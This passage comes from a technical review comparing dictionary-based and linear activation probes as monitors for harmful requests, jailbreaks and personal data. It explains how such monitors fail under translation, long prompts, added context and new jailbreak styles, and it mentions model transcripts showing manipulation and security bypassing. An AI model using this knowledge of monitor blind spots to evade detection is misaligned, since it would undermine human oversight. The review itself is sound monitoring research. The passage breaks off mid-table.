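The linear probes did much better than the dictionary probes on the translated texts, although they too were trained only on English examples. Gemma 2 must therefore represent something about these phrases that is common to English and the other languages. The two kinds of probe differed in the same way on the toy model with four features.

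In their earlier post, Kantamneni and Engels attributed the failure to the dictionaries' training data, which were mostly English. They found a latent for "control group" that identified the phrase perfectly in English but did not fire on its Spanish, German or French translations. Their explanation fits the "sidewalktree" argument. If nearly every "living room" in the training text is surrounded by English words, a single latent can represent the phrase and its English context together with little added training loss, and separating them would reduce the loss very little.

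On this account, a dictionary trained on more multilingual text might have a latent that works in every language. Kantamneni and colleagues did not train one, so this is a guess. They also did not look for a separate latent for French living rooms in the existing dictionary. If there is one, adding it to the monitor would close the gap, but someone would first have to think of testing the monitor in French.

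The size of the gap may also depend on the dictionary. For the shifted tests, the researchers chose one with an L0 of 114 because descriptions of its latents were publicly available, even though their preliminary runs had shown that dictionaries with a higher L0 make better probes.

### Removing latents that look irrelevant

There was another possible explanation for the poor results on shifted texts. The SAE probes might have relied on latents that had nothing to do with the task and happened to be useful in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks by taking the top eight latents for each, having one language model describe them, and asking another to rank the descriptions by relevance. They then removed latents from the bottom of the ranking. These are the eight for "living room":

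| Rank | Description, shortened | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms and parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Indoor places, times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Parts of a house, such as the basement | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Travel and attractions | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Technical terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
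| 8 | Laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Some of these latents are poor choices for a monitor. The one for technical terms almost separates the English texts but does slightly worse than chance in French. But keeping only the top latent raised the French AUC by just 0.024, a small part of the drop caused by translation. The more general latent for rooms did not help as a backup because it was also close to chance in French. The relevance ranking was also imperfect, since the latent for laboratory equipment came last but had the highest AUC on the French texts.

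Removing latents raised the AUC by 0.052 on the entailment task. On the third task, identifying politicians, it almost certainly lowered the AUC by 0.077. The paper's main text reports an increase of that size, but the next sentence concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix lists the task as the one failure. Irrelevant latents explain a little of the loss under covariate shift, and relevant latents that stop firing seem to explain more.

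The descriptions were also unreliable on ordinary English tasks. The best latent for places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching for Italy would have missed it. For three categories of news story, the best latent seemed to respond to the length of the text and had an AUC of about 0.99 on each. A high AUC on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents the concept in the task's name.

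### Two results that favour dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for translation in work on bioweapons prompts. They translated synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and rewrote some in encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. On these prompts, a classifier on latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a classifier on raw activations. The latent classifier's advantage was larger than on the untranslated prompts.

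The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways. Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary trained on a mix that was 90% biology data, so it probably represented the topic in unusual detail. Their classifier could draw on all the latents, using the highest value each one reached in the prompt. A question about growing a pathogen also contains many clues, only some of which have to survive translation, whereas the living-room test depended on one short phrase.

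Their result also comes from one topic, bioweapons, and has no margins of error. It did not hold for every dataset, since raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Where the latents did worse, Bricken and colleagues could close the gap by also giving the classifier the part of the activation that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. A classifier trained on that part alone did about as well as the others, so a good deal of information about bioweapons remained where a dictionary-based monitor does not read it. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty makes latent values too small, which leaves some of each direction in the unreconstructed part.

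Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a broader advantage for dictionaries on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, set each total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the full set of binary values. On toxic text, this gave F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on the last token's activation.

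Their classifiers' F1 was 15% to 20% lower when they were trained on English and tested on other languages than when they were trained on the test language. The living-room latent lost much more, which suggests that a large set of latents is less fragile than a single one. The advantage over other methods was also less clear across languages. The full set of latents reached the highest scores, but its scores varied widely, and a probe on 10 to 50 selected latents had a better average.

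### Did pooling over tokens create the advantage?

Both studies let the SAE probe use every token. Gallifant and colleagues compared the SAE probe with a linear probe that used only the last token, so their result combines the effect of the dictionary with the effect of using more of the text.

Bricken and colleagues pooled both the latents and the activations across the prompt, taking the maximum of each number in the activation. Kantamneni and colleagues object that activations pooled this way are a weak baseline. A latent is meant to represent a concept, so a high maximum indicates that the concept appeared strongly somewhere in the prompt. The individual numbers in an activation usually have no such meaning, and taking the maximum of each can combine values from unrelated tokens into a vector that the model never produced.

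They built a fairer baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to read. With $x_t$ as the activation at token $t$, its score is

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{u} e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

The vector $v$ reads the concept, as in a linear probe, and $q$ determines how much weight each token gets. Training learns both.

SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of the tasks when both used only the last token. They won on 19.6% when the SAE probe could take maximum values over the text and the baseline still used the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when each side could choose between pooling and the last token, with the new probe as the pooled baseline.

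These shares are less precise than they look. The paper mentions 60 randomly chosen tasks, but its detailed results list 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The stronger baseline therefore changed the outcome on about five tasks, which is enough to show that much of the apparent advantage came from pooling, but too few to measure precisely how much.

The individual results show where pooling helps. The table's SAE columns give the best score from two dictionaries and, for pooling, from two ways of combining the tokens.

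| Task | Linear, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, pooled | Learned token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Happy tweets | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Are two sentences logically neutral? | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Physical common sense | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

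In the first two tasks, a single word anywhere in the text can reveal the answer, and pooling the latents helps a lot. The last three tasks depend on how parts of the text relate to each other, and pooling makes the SAE probe worse on them, probably because it discards information about which words belong together. An exception is a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, where pooled and last-token SAE probes did about equally well and both were close to the linear probe.

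Either situation could arise when monitoring for harmful purposes. Some harmful requests contain words that are alarming on their own, and pooling would help find those requests. Others are harmful only because of how an ordinary chemical relates to the rest of the request, so they are more like the sentence-pair tasks.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried converting pooled latents to ones and zeros, as Gallifant and colleagues had, and the SAE probes got worse. This was not an exact replication, because they used the maximum values of 128 latents, while Gallifant and colleagues used sums over the full set. They accept that a better-tuned SAE probe might beat the baseline, but argue that the baseline should then get the same amount of tuning. A better dictionary design might also help. Across eight designs released between 2023 and 2024, they saw a slight improvement that was not statistically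 significant.

### Training on a handful of positive examples

All these comparisons rely on labelled examples, but one attraction of a dictionary is that it might detect an attack for which hardly any exist. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how well supervised probes work with one to ten positive examples and many negative ones. This ratio is realistic for a monitor because normal behaviour is easy to collect.

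The researchers tested 13 kinds of probe, including linear probes, probes that learn token weights, and SAE probes with 1,024 latents. One task was to detect spam with Gemma 2 9B, and the other was to detect dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Dishonesty is closer to a contextual attribute. A false statement is dishonest only if the model knows it is false, so the researchers kept questions that the model had answered correctly before a second prompt pressured it to answer differently.

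Using all available negative examples worked better than using only as many as there were positive ones. Averaged over the five best probes, it raised AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared. Doubling the number of positive examples with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real spam.

Larger amounts of synthetic spam made most probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the language model's style, but SAE probes kept improving with 10 or 20 times as many examples. This is some evidence for using dictionaries when real examples are very scarce, although it comes from one fairly easy task.

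Tyagi and Heimersheim also point out a weakness in the usual way of choosing latents for SAE probes, which is to compare each latent's average value in the two classes. Choosing by the difference between averages favours latents with large values, even if a latent with smaller values separates the classes better. Correcting for this improves probes that use fewer than 32 latents, so the 16-latent probes in the larger study could probably have been better.

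The results weaken the argument that supervised probes are impractical for rare misbehaviour, since a few confirmed cases may be enough to start with. Combinations remain a problem, though, because five examples of misuse can involve at most five substances, and a probe trained on them might not recognize a sixth. Extra negative examples improved Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes on email, but the improvement did not carry over reliably to spam text messages, where AUC rose by only 0.012 and recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.031.

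### Finding concepts versus detecting them

A probe needs at least one example and someone who knows what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that dictionaries are most useful when nobody knows what to look for. They attribute most of the disappointing results to tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance and then tries to detect or change it. Besides the 113 tasks, they cite a comparison on 500 concepts in which several simple methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model directly, detected the concepts better than a dictionary did.

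In the successes they describe, researchers did not name a concept in advance. In one, researchers trained a dictionary on representations of news headlines, selected the latents that predicted how many readers clicked, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without a dictionary. In another, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before a model wrote the second line of a couplet, suggesting that the model had planned the rhyme.

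The argument is that an unreliable latent is less of a problem for generating hypotheses than for monitoring. A latent that misses a third of the headlines about protests can still lead a researcher to suspect that protests matter. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and check the hypothesis without the latent. A monitor that relies on the same latent would miss a third of its cases.

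Kantamneni and colleagues' data support part of this. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and it often disagreed with the labels in a widely used grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent probe or logistic regression, presumably because it could not learn the errors. The researchers later found that logistic regression could also reveal the bad labels, but Kantamneni and Engels say the dictionary made such problems considerably easier to find. They think the logistic regression method would fail when the clue that reveals the problem is only the second or third most important.

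For safety, this suggests browsing the latents for signs of an unexpected problem, then collecting examples of it and training a supervised probe as the monitor. Someone who noticed the living-room latent could write examples in several languages instead of relying on the latent. Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem. They don't rule out using dictionaries for known concepts, and cite some encouraging results.

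Their argument works better for false discoveries than for missed ones. Checking a hypothesis will expose a latent that doesn't mean what it seemed to, but people can't check a hypothesis they never formed. Someone browsing the dictionary may never think of a general concept that entity latents have absorbed, or one too rare to get its own latent.

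## Harmful requests and personal data: dictionary monitors under changed inputs

Only eight of the 113 tasks tested probes on inputs unlike their training data, and none of those eight was about safety. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a test much closer to real monitoring. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tried them on new styles of jailbreak, meaning wording that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The linear probe was almost perfect, while SAE probes that had done well on familiar prompts got worse. Later that year, the company Goodfire reported the opposite result for personal data.

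### Harmful intent in unfamiliar wording

For training, Smith and colleagues used harmful requests from a public collection, HarmBench, and harmless instructions from another, Alpaca. For the new inputs, they used harmful requests from a third collection, AdvBench, along with ordinary chat prompts and prompts that sound toxic but aren't harmful.

They also altered many of the prompts by adding either a jailbreak or an instruction that makes a harmful request harmless, such as the question about word counts. Some of these alterations appeared only in the test:

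| | Used in training | Used only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (the request stays harmful) | "AIM", a role-play, a "cocky genius" persona, a suffix from an automated search | "Evil confidant", the Pliny "Google" prompt |
| Instructions that make the request harmless | Count the words in the text; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |

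This gave 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 new inputs. The label depended on what the user wanted, so a harmful request still counted as harmful when the jailbreak made the model comply.

The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. These were the results:

| What the probe reads | Familiar prompts | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | Could not fit the training data | Worse than the linear probe, though sometimes close |
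| A small set of latents | Almost perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| The dictionary's reconstruction | AUC 0.002 below the linear probe | AUC 0.048 below the linear probe |
| The raw activation (linear probe) | AUC 1.0 | AUC 0.999 |

Smith and colleagues tried sets of 2 to 50 latents. They write in their summary that a probe needs about 20 to fit the training data, but their detailed results suggest that five close most of the gap. Either way, no single latent in these dictionaries corresponded to harmful intent, so a monitor that relied on one would have missed many harmful requests even without a new jailbreak.

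The researchers suspected that the dictionaries were at a disadvantage because Google DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text instead of conversations. They trained new dictionaries on chats and also continued training the old ones on chats. Both methods helped about equally, closing only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

Adding the probes' own training prompts to the dictionary's training data made no significant difference. It should have helped if harmful intent lacked a good latent only because it was rare. This is weak evidence against rarity as the main cause, because the extra training was short and the results varied from run to run.

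The linear probe's AUC of 0.999 leaves no room for another method to do better, so the experiment could show that SAE probes were worse or equal but not that they were more robust. A monitor also needs a threshold, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that thresholds for harmful-request probes did not carry over from one dataset to another. On an independent set of prompts, those linear probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Detecting harmful intent is therefore harder in general than Smith and colleagues' near-perfect score suggests.

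### Does the dictionary discard what the probe needs?

SAE probes could be worse simply because the dictionary loses part of the activation. Smith and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. If the probe reads along a direction $v$, its score before adding a bias is

$$v \cdot \hat{x} = v \cdot c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\,(v \cdot d_i)$$

This is a weighted sum of every latent in the dictionary, with the weight of latent $i$ fixed at $v \cdot d_i$. It is the closest the experiment came to a probe on all latents. A probe with freely chosen weights might do better, so the result is a lower bound on how much information the latents contain.

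On familiar prompts, the probe performed almost as well with the dictionary's reconstruction as without it. On new inputs, its AUC with the reconstruction was about 0.95, so the chance of ranking a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one rose from roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The dictionary had discarded information that the probe needed only on the new inputs.

One possible reason is that a familiar prompt contains many clues to the right answer, and the probe can lose several of them. Another is that reconstruction gets worse on unusual text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) measured this by adding typing errors to text. As the share of errors grew, the dictionary's reconstruction error and the number of latents that fired spuriously both increased.

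Tillman and Mossing tested the objection in another way, on GPT-4o. Their dictionary kept only the 64 largest latent values on each token. They found no substantial difference between probes on these values and probes on all the values before the smaller ones were removed. Sparsity was therefore not what limited their SAE probes, at least when the test data resembled the training data.

Changing the language led to a loss similar to the one on jailbreaks. Among probes trained to detect harassment and violence in English passages, those on SAE latents did worse on other languages than those on the raw activation with the same English score. The gap was smaller when the change was from single messages to conversations. Across both categories and both kinds of change, reading latents hurt in two of four cases. Adding a question about the category to the end of the passage and probing the raw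 activation there was more reliable, although this requires running the model again.

The objection is correct but incomplete, because how a dictionary divides up an activation seems to matter as well as how much of the activation it keeps. Extra training on chats reduced the loss from reconstruction by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, while it closed about half of the gap for SAE probes. These figures come from different kinds of probe, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the chat-trained dictionaries helped mostly by arranging the information better.

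### Why a few latents generalized worse

Smith and colleagues had expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence. They suggested four reasons why sparse probes did worse than expected:

- Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary.
- The right concepts may exist in the model, but the dictionary may represent them poorly.
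- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real concepts, which gives a sparse probe no reason to prefer the real ones.

They guessed that several of these were true at once. Better training could fix the second and third problems, but the first would limit any dictionary. Absorption would be an example of the second, although the experiment did not test for it. The fourth is less likely to explain this result, because the researchers had used latents to find and remove accidental patterns before training the final probes.

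One latent that seemed to detect question marks was among the best at separating the two training sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates how useful the dictionary was to the project.

A commenter on the post offered a version of the first explanation, suggesting that the model may have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that closely resembles the datasets' concept of harmful intent but differs from it. A dictionary that represents the model's concept perfectly would then do slightly worse on the human labels. It could still be better at predicting what the model will do, which the experiment did not measure. That wouldn't help someone whose job is to catch harmful requests, because the monitor has to follow the human definition.

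### The decision to deprioritize SAE research

Smith and colleagues decided to move away from fundamental research on SAEs, at least for now. They said the harmful-intent result would not have been enough by itself to prompt this decision. Other groups had also obtained disappointing results when they used dictionaries to remove knowledge from models, steer their behaviour or detect deception. The clearest successes often involved narrow tasks. The team still thought dictionaries were useful for exploring data and investigating strange behaviour, and encouraged others to study the known flaws.

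In an exchange with Marks, co-author Neel Nanda said that the team disagreed about how much the experiment should count. In his view, harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a method that can't find it has a serious weakness. Nanda would have accepted SAE probes that came close to the linear probe, but he thought the large gap meant that the dictionaries had failed to find the right concepts. Another co-author, Arthur Conmy, had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general.

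Marks thought a bad result would count against the idea that simple classifiers are more robust, not against dictionaries. Even if a dictionary broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalize better than one that uses everything. Smith and colleagues partly conceded this, since they were no longer sure that even an ideal dictionary should do better.

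Marks argues that a fairer test would let a person use the descriptions to decide which latents the probe may read. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this by removing irrelevant latents, with mixed results. However, Marks's argument does not justify using a single latent as a monitor. A perfect dictionary would presumably have a latent for harmful intent if the model had that concept, but no latent in these dictionaries worked well enough on its own.

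### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a case in which SAE probes generalized better. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to detect and filter out names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to its AI agents.

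Goodfire could not train the probes on real messages for privacy reasons, so it trained them on messages written by a language model and then tested them on three kinds of data. The first resembled the training messages, the second included artificial messages with more realistic formatting, and the third came from Rakuten's traffic. The real messages were more varied in format and length, and they contained the four types of personal data in different proportions.

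The monitor ran on a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processed each message alongside the main one. At layer 12, a dictionary of 32,768 latents rewrote the activation for each token, and a classifier decided which type of personal data the token belonged to, if any. Goodfire compared this SAE probe with several alternatives:

- Classifiers on the raw activation, using two methods that combine many decision trees
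- Attention probes, which learn which tokens to read, on either raw activations or latents
- DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire trained specifically for the task

Recall mattered most, because a missed address would remain in the data. The SAE probe had higher recall than the other probes, especially on real messages. It matched DeBERTa when a prediction had to cover exactly the right tokens, but DeBERTa did better when covering half of them was enough.

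Goodfire also reports F1 scores of 96% for the SAE probe and 51% for the same small model when it was prompted to find personal data. This shows that probing can extract information that a model doesn't use well when asked, but the comparison doesn't test whether latents are better than raw activations. The probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, which performed about as well. A probe on raw activations would be just as cheap, so these savings aren't evidence for latents either.

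The choice of classifiers may have favoured the dictionary. A decision tree splits on one number at a time, which suits latents better than the individual numbers of a raw activation. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept the best classifier for each kind of input, but didn't report a separate score for a linear probe. The attention probe on latents also did worse than the winning method, even though both used the same dictionary, so the classifier made a difference.

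Goodfire was surprised by the result and suggested several explanations. The change from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier studies. The task required a decision about each token instead of about a whole prompt, and much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. The dictionary was also smaller relative to the model than most, which may have reduced feature splitting.

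On data like the training messages, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the mixed set but not in English alone, which supports the idea that language mattered. The explanation based on dictionary size looks weaker, because the dictionary in the Japanese test was four times as large relative to its model and the SAE probe still did better. However, that test also used a different version of the model, so it doesn't isolate either factor. When Goodfire deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, SAE probes generally did better even in English, unlike in the study of 113 datasets.

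The Japanese result is consistent with the failure of the "living room" latent in French, because Goodfire included Japanese text when training both the dictionary and the probes, while the living-room test used almost entirely English training data. A dictionary-based monitor may work well in several languages if its developers include them in the training data.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), steering a model's behaviour through selected latents prevented new types of jailbreak better than steering with directions in the raw activations. This is evidence that the latents were related to how jailbreaks work, but it doesn't show that they can detect jailbreaks, because changing a few latents can stop an attack even if none of them would reliably reveal it.

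### The same request in a new setting

None of these studies shows what happens to individual latents when someone presents the same request differently. Mei and Ma measured this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), using 27 dictionaries for eight language models. They took 1,000 short texts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater", and changed each one in six ways. They compared the latents at the last token of a phrase that stayed the same.

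In the table, overlap is the number of latents active both before and after the change, divided by the number active before the change, after it, or both. The last two columns come from a separate test of safety probes.

| Change | Overlap of active latents | Decisions changed, Gemma 3 4B | Decisions changed, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence added before | 0.38 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
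| Competing task added before | 0.36 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Instruction such as "Restate and answer" | 0.39 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Formatting such as a "Prompt:" label | 0.38 | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| A word replaced, such as "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 | 4.6% | 5.5% |

Adding an unrelated sentence before the text switched off almost half of the active latents and switched on about as many new ones. Replacing a word in the text switched off only 13%. The changes were also fairly systematic. Mei and Ma identified latents that changed substantially and in the same direction across several versions of a text, and these moved in that direction again in 95% of new versions. Most of the change in these latents was a decrease.

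This is a problem for anyone who tests a latent on short, isolated sentences and then relies on it in long conversations. But the dictionary may not be at fault. A language model uses earlier tokens to compute the activations at later ones, so added text also changes the activations themselves. When Mei and Ma prevented the small model Pythia from using the added context, the change in its latents shrank to less than a tenth of its original size. The dictionary was therefore mostly reflecting a real change inside the model.

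The safety test used 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, split into 1,200 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. Two SAE probes, one for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B, were trained only on unaltered prompts. Their thresholds were meant to keep false alarms on harmless prompts at or below 5%. On unaltered test prompts, the Gemma probe missed 23% of harmful requests and the Llama probe missed 33%, with false-alarm rates of 7% and 6%.

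How safely a probe gets a prompt right is its decision margin,

$$m(x) = y\,\big(z(x) - t\big)$$

where $z(x)$ is the probe's score, $t$ is the threshold, and $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and $-1$ for a harmless one. A positive margin means that the decision is correct. If $w_i$ is the weight of latent $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is how much its scaled value changes, the change in the margin is exactly

$$\Delta m = y \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i$$

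A large change in a latent therefore has no effect on the probe's output if the probe gives that latent no weight, and changes in several latents can cancel out. The Gemma probe gave weight to only 415 of the dictionary's 65,536 latents.

This helps to explain why only 4.2% to 9.5% of the decisions changed even when half of the active latents did. The AUC stayed above 0.90 in every case. Extra punctuation lowered the Llama probe's average margin almost as much as a competing task did, though it changed far fewer latents. Adding an unrelated sentence hardly changed the average margin. Counting the latents that change is a poor way to predict whether a monitor will fail.

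The original prompt's distance from the threshold was more useful, and alone predicted repeated failures with an AUC of 0.86 for Gemma and 0.90 for Llama. Adding the effect of about 20 consistently changing latents raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.96. When Mei and Ma restored those latents to their original values, about 72% of the wrong decisions became correct. They used the true labels for these calculations, so the method can diagnose a monitor after the fact but can't serve as a warning system for live traffic.

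Compared with small edits, added context and wrappers reduced the Gemma probe's margin more for harmless prompts and less for harmful ones. Both effects mean higher scores, so this probe would tend to raise more false alarms on longer prompts rather than miss more attacks.

The safety test has no linear probe on raw activations. Since the activations change with the context, such a probe might have changed its decisions at least as often. The results show how an SAE probe behaves when the setting changes, but they can't show that using a dictionary makes a monitor less stable.

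### What developers use in 2026

Google and Anthropic have both described monitors that read raw activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes for cyberattack requests in user-facing versions of Gemini. None of the 16 classifiers in its main comparison uses a dictionary.

Their results also show how badly a simple linear probe can fail when inputs change. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on harmful requests placed in or around computer code, in prompts up to about a million tokens long. Some of the error rates were:

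| | Simple linear probe | Probe chosen for further tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11% | 7% | 14% |

The simple probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a harmful request of 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up less than 0.01% of the average and has almost no effect on the score. Another method tested trained its linear probe in the same way but took the highest value of a running average. It missed under 2% of the long attacks, so the linear direction evidently still worked in long prompts. But it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, which makes it impractical. The chosen probe instead learns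 which tokens matter within short stretches of text and takes the highest result.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a two-stage defence against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language model. The final score combines the outputs of both stages. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The paper mentions classifiers on SAE latents only as related work.

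According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with dictionary latents as one of several tools for investigating the model's behaviour. A June 2026 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, says that latents found during such investigations can also serve as probes on other transcripts. It describes two practical problems: even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent values, and many latents concern matters unrelated to safety, such as syntax.

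Latents can also be used to search past transcripts, which falls between investigation and monitoring. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search through transcripts from the model's training. It flagged transcripts with latent values in the top 1%, which led to episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. This is a sensible way to find examples for people to read. A missed episode matters less here than in a live monitor, because one clear example can reveal a type of misbehaviour. But flagging the highest values gives no estimate of recall, and it would tend to miss an episode in which a more specific latent had absorbed the relevant one.

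Rakuten is the exception among these companies because it deployed Goodfire's SAE probes. Goodfire calls this the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model. The available documents, which don't cover every monitor these companies run, suggest that developers mostly use supervised probes on raw activations to catch known kinds of misuse, and dictionaries to look for unexpected behaviour.

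### New inputs and new combinations

These tests changed several things at once, so a drop in performance doesn't show that a monitor has trouble with combinations. A test of what Barin-Pacela and colleagues call compositional shift would use new pairings of familiar parts.

| Test | What changed | Were both parts familiar? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent (Smith and colleagues) | Source of the prompts, jailbreaks, harmless instructions | No, the jailbreaks and instructions were new as well |
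| Personal data (Goodfire) | Artificial messages became real ones | Unknown, since nobody controlled the pairings |
| Altered prompts (Mei and Ma) | Context, formatting or wording | No, the probes had trained only on unaltered prompts |
| Long attacks (Kramár and colleagues) | Length and surrounding code | Partly, since training included short attacks and ordinary coding requests |

However, the harmful-intent experiment provides some evidence about contextual attributes. Its training data contained dangerous text both as real requests and inside harmless questions about the number of words. A probe that detected only dangerous subjects would have misclassified many of these cases. The linear probe's nearly perfect score therefore suggests that Gemma 2 represents a user's purpose separately from the subject, and that a single direction can identify that purpose.

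The probes on small sets of latents also did almost perfectly on familiar prompts, including those with familiar harmless instructions. The dictionary must therefore contain usable information about purpose, spread over several latents, but these probes did not use it as well on the new inputs.

The overall score doesn't show which inputs caused the errors. The SAE probes might have missed harmful requests with the two new jailbreaks, or flagged text that the user only wanted in capital letters. They might also have made errors on prompts from new sources, which would have little to do with combinations. Separate scores for each change would help narrow this down. A cleaner test would include every subject and every instruction in training but hold out certain pairs of them for testing.

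## Withheld pairs of concepts: a test on combinations never seen in training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran such a test on artificial activations, where they knew every concept's direction and controlled which concepts appeared together. Linear probes and SAEs both made many errors on combinations missing from the training data. A slower method that was given the true directions made very few.

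### Two pairs for training and a third for the test

The smallest version of the test uses the three-concept design described earlier. Training inputs contain either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and test inputs contain concepts 1 and 3. Each concept present has a strength between 0 and 1, and the classifier must decide whether concept 1's strength is above 0.5.

Concept 1 could be a harmful purpose, concept 2 a pesticide and concept 3 a cleaning product. The training data would contain harmful requests about the pesticide and harmless requests that mention both products. The test would contain harmful requests about the cleaning product.

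A classifier can do well in training without isolating concept 1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe one that tracks concept 2 instead, because concept 1 never appears without it. But when there are exactly three concepts, every training input contains concept 2, so its presence doesn't help predict concept 1. Concept 3 is more informative, since concept 1 is always absent when concept 3 is present. A classifier that learns this will tend to miss concept 1 in the test, where concept 3 is always present.

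Tracking the companions of concept 1 works better in the larger experiments. When concept 1 is present in training, all its companions come from the first half of the list of concepts. When it is absent, the active concepts can come from anywhere in the list. With 100 concepts and ten active at once, an input without concept 1 has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of drawing all ten from the first half. The companions are therefore almost enough to tell whether concept 1 is present, though not how strong it is. In the test, all its companions come from the second half, which in training would have meant that concept 1 was absent.

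### A classifier that is perfect in training and misses half the new cases

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also work out the geometry when the three concepts share a two-dimensional activation space. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart, with $a_1$ twice as long as the other two:

$$a_1 = (2,\,0), \qquad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

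To be right on every input with concepts 1 and 2, a linear classifier has to ignore concept 2 completely. It therefore needs a vector $b$ with $b \cdot a_2 = 0$, and we can scale it so that $b \cdot a_1 = 1$. In two dimensions these conditions leave only one choice, and it gives $b \cdot a_3 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. The score is then

$$b \cdot x = z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} z_3$$

| Concepts in the input | Score | Result with a threshold of 0.5 |
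|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | $z_1$ | Always correct |
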